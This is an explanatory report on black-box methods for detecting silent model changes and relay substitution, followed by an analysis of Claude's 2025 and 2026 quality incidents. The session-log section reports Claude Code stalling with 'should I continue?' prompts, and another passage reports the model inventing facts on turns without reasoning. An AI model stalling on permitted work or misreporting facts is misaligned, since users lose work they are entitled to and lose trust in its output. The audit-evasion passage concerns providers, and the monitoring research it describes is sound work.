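The theory treats the temperature as very low but above zero, while the experiments mostly set it to exactly zero, where the variation comes from numerical noise. Many services behaved differently at zero than the trend at low temperatures implied, perhaps because the software handles zero as a special case. B3IT also depends on this noise, which makes logprob tracking harder. If a provider removed the noise completely, the answers to border inputs would stop varying at zero. But the observer could then compare answers directly, since any difference would mean that something had changed.

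#### False alarms

In its simplest form, the test raises an alarm if a token appears in the reference answers but not in the new ones, or the reverse. With 50 reference answers and two equally likely tokens, both tokens are almost certain to appear in the reference. But even if the model hasn't changed, three new answers have a 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4 chance of all being the same, which would raise a false alarm. An observer who tested five such prompts each time would get at least one false alarm about 76% of the time.

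The experiments therefore use a graded measure, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' old and new shares. For a border input that was split evenly in the reference, three new answers can give these values:

| New answers | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two of one token, one of the other | 0.17 |
| Three of the same token | 0.5 |
| Three of a token never seen before | 1 |

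Chauvin and colleagues average the distance over five prompts. If nothing has changed and the draws are independent, the average reaches 0.5 only when all five prompts give three identical answers, which has a probability of (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. With hourly checks, this would still happen about nine times a year, so on live services they reported a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four.

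The rule is strict enough to miss some real changes. If the reference split was 60 to 40 and the model now always returns the more common token, the distance is only 0.4. The rule also assumes that chance deviations don't last. If a provider sent an observer's requests to different processors for a week, the answers could shift all week even if the weights hadn't changed.

#### Results

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT achieved an AUROC of 90% for $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, run at temperature zero, reached 61% at a similar cost and needed $67 to reach 88%. B3IT detected even a single step of fine-tuning with an AUROC of 87%. Logprob tracking did slightly better than B3IT overall, as expected given its better access.

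| | Model Equality Testing | Logprob tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output needed | Whole answers | Logprobs of the first token | First token |
| Quantity compared | Tokens at each position | Average logprob of each token | Shares of the tied tokens |
| Requests per hour | 25 | 1 | 15 |
| Cost per year | $146 | $0.14 | $2.20 |
| AUROC | 67.0% | 91.5% | 90% |

The first two AUROCs come from the original TinyChange and the third from the extended version, so the last row isn't a strict comparison. The costs are also hard to compare directly. A request costs about the same with logprob tracking as with B3IT, but B3IT completes a check in 15 requests, while logprob tracking spreads its check over many hours.

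For the live trial, Chauvin and colleagues searched 93 inexpensive endpoints for border inputs and monitored 53 where they found them. They queried these endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified eight persistent changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, a redirect on January 29, 2026 from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Two more affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had announced on January 23 that it was redirecting that model to a newer version, so the other two companies may have done the same. Chauvin and colleagues don't explain the remaining five changes.

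The confirmed case shows that the method can find a real substitution on a commercial service. It provides little evidence about the method's sensitivity, because a completely different model is the easiest kind of change to detect. The trial also did not measure how many changes the method missed, which would require a full record of the changes the providers made.

### Models that hide their reasoning

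Reasoning models make single-token tests harder because they write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If the service returns the reasoning, the observer can use its first token. Otherwise, the first visible token comes after hundreds or thousands of hidden ones. The observer pays for those hidden tokens, and a tie in the model's choice of first token may no longer be detectable in the visible output.

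In a separate survey of 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues tried turning reasoning off and then allowing small amounts of it. They found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints. Amazon Bedrock hid the reasoning on two endpoints, both serving OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, so they could not observe the first token there.

Border inputs also have to be found separately for each model. The odds that an input was a border input for one model were only 1.07 times as high if it was one for a different model, compared with 2.40 times as high if it was one for the same model at another provider. After each detected change, the observer therefore has to find new border inputs before monitoring can resume, which takes fewer than 1,500 short requests on most of the services where they exist.

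### Relay services

Many users buy access through relays, which resell other companies' models, often at a discount or in countries that the developer doesn't serve. A relay can save money by sending requests to a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial relays whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the relays. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to special prompts with known models' answers, and three more deviated substantially from the official service. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through the relays.

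The drop in accuracy alone doesn't prove that the relays used a different model, because an unreliable connection or altered settings could also cause wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues treat a result as evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches another specific model, and they say that even a match isn't proof. Their results cover three relays chosen partly for popularity, not the other 14.

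#### Asking a model to choose at random

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number, letter or colour from a list, a model picks some options more often than others, and which ones it favours differs between models. The method asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers to each question from a trusted source.

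A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question. The Cauchy combination test then merges the five p-values, giving great weight to the smallest. For example, one p-value of 0.0001 and four of 0.5 combine to about 0.0005. This suits an audit in which only one question distinguishes the two models.

The audit was tested on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with each one substituted for every other. For the four advertised models examined in detail, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time. One audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048, plus up to $0.96 to collect the stored answers.

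The method is better at detecting that a relay's answers differ than at showing why. Miao and colleagues also kept the model the same and changed its settings, for example by adding a system prompt or lowering the temperature. When they told DeepSeek Flash to answer directly, answer in lowercase, use a fixed format or choose evenly among the options, the audit rejected it at least 99% of the time. It rejected Claude Sonnet 5.5 at most 31% of the time after minor changes. A rejection is therefore evidence that the relay's service differs from the official one, but the cause could be an added system prompt rather than a different model.

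#### Relays that substitute only some of the time

A relay can make substitution harder to detect by sending only a share of requests to the cheaper model. Its answers are then a mixture, and an observer who knows both models' habits can estimate the share. Suppose the advertised model picks the number 7 in 60% of cases and the substitute does so in 20%. If the relay returns 7 in 48% of cases, the substitute's share is

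(0.60 − 0.48) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 30%

Black-box shift estimation uses the same calculation to work out how many patients are sick. Miao and colleagues combine the evidence from all five questions and try every candidate model. In simulations with half the requests substituted, the typical error was about six percentage points with 50 answers per question and three with 200. The simulations used stored answers and always included the true substitute among the candidates, so estimates for a real relay would probably be less accurate.

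*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also uses the returned text to estimate what share of responses come from a substituted model, and calculates how many queries an audit needs instead of fixing the number in advance. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) checks relays for more than model identity, examining tool permissions and billed usage as well as answers.

### Services that recognize the probes

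All of these tests fail if the service treats the observer's probes differently from other requests. A relay could send anything that looks like an audit to the genuine model, or a provider could store old logprobs for the letter "x" and keep returning them. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider that did this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and, if caught, would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

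That argument is more convincing for a large company than for the relays Zhang and colleagues studied. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 relays, and four had closed by the time of writing.

Cheap probes are also easy to recognize, because few customers repeatedly send a single letter and ask for one token in return. Border inputs are harder to list in advance, since each observer can find different ones, but they are still strange, very short prompts. Model Equality Testing works with any prompts, so a company can use the questions its customers ask, which a relay can hardly recognize as an audit.

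A provider can also obstruct a test without intending to deceive anyone. On September 24, 2025, the minimum output for GPT-4.1 rose to 16 tokens for requests made through the gateway OpenRouter, but not for requests sent directly to OpenAI. A monitor that requested one token at a time through OpenRouter would have stopped working that afternoon.

### When a change makes the answers worse

None of the three change tests shows whether a detected change is an improvement. For one endpoint at the provider Chutes, logprob tracking detected a change in which the tokens differed but their probabilities were the same. The likely cause was a superficial change in how the software converts text to tokens.

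The size of a change is only a rough guide to the harm. Gao and colleagues found that the MMD between versions of a model explained about 39% of the variation in the difference between their accuracies on programming problems (R² = 0.392). Some pairs had a large MMD and almost the same accuracy because both versions failed nearly every problem, but in different ways. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but the main difference seemed to be that its answers were less varied, which a user who wants predictable text might prefer.

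As with GPT-4 in 2023, only a benchmark or a sample of human-checked answers can show whether quality has fallen. Running a full benchmark all the time is expensive. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the *DailyBench* project ran one on five models four times a day, but closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Quality can also fall without triggering an alarm, for example if a provider shortens long answers during busy hours but leaves the first token unchanged. Faults that affect only some requests are also hard to detect. Suppose one request in ten goes to a faulty server that always returns the same one of two tied tokens. That token's share rises from 50% to 55%. An observer would need about 1,100 answers to detect the difference reliably, but B3IT collects three per prompt in each check. A fault that affected only some requests contributed to the decline in the quality of Claude's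 answers in 2025.

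## Claude's quality losses in 2025 and 2026

Users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers in August 2025 and again in March 2026, and both times Anthropic eventually confirmed faults. The 2025 faults were in the servers that run the models, and the 2026 faults were in Claude Code, a program that lets a model read, edit and run a developer's code. Most of what is known about the causes comes from Anthropic's postmortems, because nobody outside the company can inspect its servers.

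### August and September 2025: three faults in the servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in time.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 5 | About 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 start going to the wrong servers |
| August 25 | A faulty server setting starts corrupting some output |
| August 26 | New token-selection code exposes a compiler bug |
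| August 29 | A routine load-balancing change sends more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints spike |
| August 31 | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| September 2 | Anthropic reverses the faulty setting |
| September 4 | Anthropic begins correcting the routing and withdraws the new token-selection code for Haiku 3.5 |
| September 12 | Anthropic withdraws that code for Opus 3 |
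| September 17 | Anthropic publishes the postmortem |

Anthropic had set up the wrong servers for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. It doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests. The routing was "sticky", so once a conversation reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message misrouted. Some of them got a long run of bad answers, while most other users noticed nothing. On Amazon's cloud service, never more than 0.18% of requests were misrouted.

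The corrupted output came from an optimization that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. An answer to an English question could contain a Thai word, or code could contain an obvious syntax error. In its first notice, Anthropic said that answers from Opus 4.1 had been worse for 56.5 hours (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*).

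The third and subtlest fault affected how Claude chooses each token. Claude picks at random from the most likely candidates, using just enough of them to reach a combined probability of, typically, 99% or 99.9%. Each model runs on many chips, so the software has to compare candidates across them. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so they could give different results for which token was most likely. When they did, that token was sometimes dropped from the list. Anthropic had noticed this at temperature zero in December 2024 and added a workaround. The new code of August 26 corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in the fast, approximate method for finding the top candidates. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, that method returned completely wrong results.

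Losing the top candidate matters most when its probability is close to 100%. Suppose the candidates after "The capital of France is" are "Paris" with 98%, "the" with 1.5% and "Lyon" with 0.5%. If "Paris" drops out, the software rescales the other two to total 100%, and the model writes "Lyon" a quarter of the time.

#### Why the faults took weeks to find

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases, in which a small group of users gets a change first. The benchmarks didn't show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

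Dilution probably hid the rest. Suppose a model gets 70% on a benchmark of 500 questions, and misrouting a request halves its chance of getting a right answer. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.3 points, while chance alone moves it by about two points. With 16% misrouted, it falls by 5.6 points. An observer could notice that, but only if the benchmark's requests are routed the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic later promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such errors.

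Anthropic doesn't say exactly why the canary releases failed. One likely reason is that a small group of users sees few bad answers when a fault is intermittent. The token-selection bug was especially erratic. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there as a precaution.

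The first complaints, in early August, looked like the usual variation in feedback. Later ones described different symptoms on different platforms, which suggested random decline rather than a single cause. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Complaints spiked on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change because such changes are routine.

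### March and April 2026: three changes around an unchanged model

Claude Code is a harness, the software around a model that writes its system prompt, stores the conversation and carries out its tool calls, such as reading a file or running a test. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in the harness.

| Change | Start | End | Models |
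|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limit on the length of text | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic says its API was not affected. A developer who sent the model the same request as in February would have got the same service, but Claude Code had started sending different requests. Two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, had the same problems.

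The effort setting controls how long a model reasons before it acts. Anthropic lowered the default to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. A message in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most stayed on medium. Internal evaluations had shown that medium effort slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. Anthropic knowingly accepted the small loss, a decision it later called "the wrong tradeoff".

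Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the reasons for earlier edits are available in later turns. Anthropic also caches a processed copy of each session's text, which reduces the processing needed for the next request. The cached copy expires after an hour without activity, so Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning once at that point to avoid processing it again. A bug made Claude Code drop reasoning on every later turn as well, so the model kept losing the reasons for its earlier edits. Each deletion also made the cache useless for the next request, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

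This bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, made it hard to reproduce. How common idle sessions are depends on the user, though Anthropic calls them a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 of his own sessions that he had left for an hour or more, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in fresh ones.

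The length limit was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the system prompt to see the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit. Anthropic later gave its code-review tool the change that had caused the caching bug, together with all the relevant code. The tool found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

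### The session logs from a compiler project

The best-known outside evidence came three weeks before the postmortem. *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (vibecodehq.pages.dev) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, filed a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page on April 2. Her collaborator Ben Vanik posted the full analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1. The logs seem to be Vanik's, and Claude Opus 4.6 analysed them and wrote the text, though news coverage credits Laurenzo with the analysis.

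| | January 30 – February 12 | February 13 – March 7 | March 8 – 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These session-level statistics describe how the model worked over many steps, and an observer can count them without judging any single answer. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an engineer's blog post from agent-hypervisor.ai, mentions readers who distrusted a report on Claude's quality losses because Claude had written it. The post replies that reads and edits are mechanical counts. That seems right for the counts, but it doesn't make Claude's explanations of them reliable.

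The dates fit both sides' explanations less well than most accounts suggest. Reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 5.2 a week later and 2.8 in the week of February 16, so most of the fall came at least two weeks before the first change listed in Anthropic's postmortem. The length limit was introduced two weeks after the logs end, and the caching bug overlaps only their last week. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that the symptoms align closely with the three causes, but only the lower effort setting overlaps with much of the data. The caching bug may have contributed to the rise in interruptions to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls in the final period, which began on March 24.

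Vanik's work also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a compiler. In March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects, and API requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. The first period also has much less data. Its 72 edits to unread files were 6.2% of all edits in that period, which implies a total of about 1,160, compared with roughly 14,900 in the third period. Most of the January logs were lost, so a longer baseline isn't available.

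Vanik wrote a script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" and forced the model to keep working. It fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. This is the most quoted figure but also the weakest. He added each phrase in response to a specific incident, so the count before March 8 may be zero partly because the script wasn't yet in place. The published breakdowns also don't match the total, as the counts by category add up to 149 and the counts by date to 176.

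#### The causes that Laurenzo and Vanik inferred

Laurenzo and Vanik concluded that the model was reasoning less. From early March, Claude Code hid the reasoning text, so Vanik estimated its length from a signature attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks where both the text and the signature were available, the correlation was 0.971. The estimated median length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 later that month.

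| Inferred cause | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| Less reasoning in March | Partly confirmed, through the lower default effort from March 4 |
| About two-thirds less reasoning by late February | Left open, since the postmortem lists no change before March |
| Hiding the reasoning concealed a cut | Disputed, since Anthropic says that the hiding changed only the display |
| Less reasoning when the servers are busy | Denied in general terms |

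Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on April 6 and also pointed to adaptive thinking, which Anthropic had introduced with Opus 4.6 in February. It lets the model decide on each turn how much to reason. Its introduction fits the timing of the fall much better than anything in the postmortem. Opus 4.6 may also have worked differently from its predecessor in other ways.

vibecodehq.pages.dev quotes Laurenzo's answer that no combination of effort settings had cured the problem in her team's tests. Cherny then examined five sessions from another user, all at high effort. Writing as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, he reported that the turns on which the model had invented facts contained no reasoning at all, while turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking had allocated too little and said that Anthropic was investigating. The postmortem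 does not mention it. Either the suspicion proved wrong or a fourth cause remains undocumented, and nothing Anthropic has published settles which.

### Disputes over Anthropic's account

In both episodes, users suspected that Anthropic was giving worse answers to save computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes such speculation in August 2025. Anthropic replied in its first postmortem that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. In 2026 it told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). A shortage of computing power gives Anthropic a motive to reduce quality, but doesn't show that it did so.

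Vanik's logs offer only weak support for the suspicion. He reported that the median signature length varied 8.8-fold between hours of the day after March 8, compared with 2.6-fold before, and took this as a sign of rationing. But the hour with the highest median contained only 13 blocks of reasoning, and the next highest only 50. Without those two hours, the variation falls back to 2.6-fold.

The critics have a better argument about the effort setting. Anthropic wrote in April that it never intentionally degrades its models, yet it had deliberately chosen a default effort setting that scored slightly lower in its own tests. The statement is true of the model's weights, but Claude Code users get the model and the settings together and could reasonably call it misleading.

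Late disclosure is another fair complaint. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), the software executive Rajesh Jethwa notes that the postmortem appeared about seven weeks after the first change, and argues that developers need notices while an incident is still under investigation. Anthropic was somewhat quicker in 2025. A blogger wrote in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) that Anthropic should publish its change logs, routing percentages and rollout times. Eight days later, Anthropic's 2025 postmortem gave the percentages and dates but not the logs.

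Some of the figures quoted against Anthropic are weak evidence of a decline. Nolan reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality, but she gives no details of the tasks or the scoring. She also cites tests by Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. The older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, which is almost the same rate.

InfoQ collected two complaints that the postmortem doesn't address. Users said that Claude Code passed tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, and that this was visible only in detailed logs. One user claimed that the length instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. InfoQ reported no independent confirmation of either claim.

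A later incident seems to have been more ordinary. IsDown's *Degraded performance for multiple models* (2026) records about three hours of elevated errors across several Claude models on August 18, 2026. Failed requests are easy to see from outside, and the notice doesn't mention worse answers.

### Which outside signals could have shown each fault

The next table is an analysis of how each fault worked, and not the result of a test. "Confidence" here means token probabilities.

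| Fault | Confidence | API probes | Repeated benchmark | Session statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Unclear | Only near the peak | Only near the peak | Perhaps |
| Corrupted output | Could mislead | Unlikely | Perhaps | Yes |
| Faulty token selection | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Unlikely |
| Lower default effort | Unlikely | No | Perhaps, through Claude Code | Yes |
| Discarded reasoning | Unlikely | No | Only with long pauses | Yes |
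| Length limit | Unlikely | No | Only with thousands of runs | Yes |

Low confidence would have been a poor sign of the corrupted output, because the fault gave the wrong tokens a high probability. Counting characters from the wrong alphabet is simpler and more reliable, and Anthropic has since added such a test to its deployment process. If the service reported token probabilities from before the selection step, they might have revealed the faulty token selection, because the model would have returned unlikely tokens when a far more likely one was available.

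Dilution weakens API probes just as it weakens benchmarks. Suppose two tokens were tied and the wrong servers always returned the same one. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, that token's share would rise from 50% to 50.4%, and an observer would need about 170,000 answers to detect the change reliably. With 16% misrouted, the share would rise to 58% and about 420 answers would be enough, but misrouting was that high for only an hour. Probes sent straight to the API could not have detected the three faults of 2026, because the model behind it had not changed. They could still have helped rule out the model as the cause.

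A benchmark that runs through Claude Code can detect faults in the harness. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes one that runs daily and was set up in response to the 2025 postmortem. In January 2026, qwesr123 reported in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the tracker showed a drop of about 4% over the past month, before any of the changes that Anthropic later described. Small drops take many runs to confirm. If a model solves 60% of tasks, an observer would need about 4,200 runs before a three-point fall and 4,200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or fewer if both sets used the same tasks. At 50 runs a day, each set of 4,200 would take nearly three months, but the length limit lasted four days. Any benchmark that never pauses for an hour during a task would have missed the caching bug.

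Session statistics look most promising for the 2026 faults. The number of words between tool calls should have fallen sharply within a day of the length limit. An observer could have detected the lower effort setting from logs of reasoning length or response time. For the caching bug, an observer could have compared the same session before and after a long pause, counting repeated steps and edits to files Claude hadn't read. This would have avoided much of the trouble with Vanik's comparison, because the project, the user and usually the task stay the same.

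Usage records can also reveal changes. agent-hypervisor.ai reports that Sean Swanson examined 119,866 API calls and found that Claude Code began storing most cached text for five minutes on March 6, after previously storing all of it for an hour. An Anthropic employee confirmed that the change was intentional. The blog later attributed Swanson's finding to the caching bug, but that bug shipped on March 26, almost three weeks after the change.
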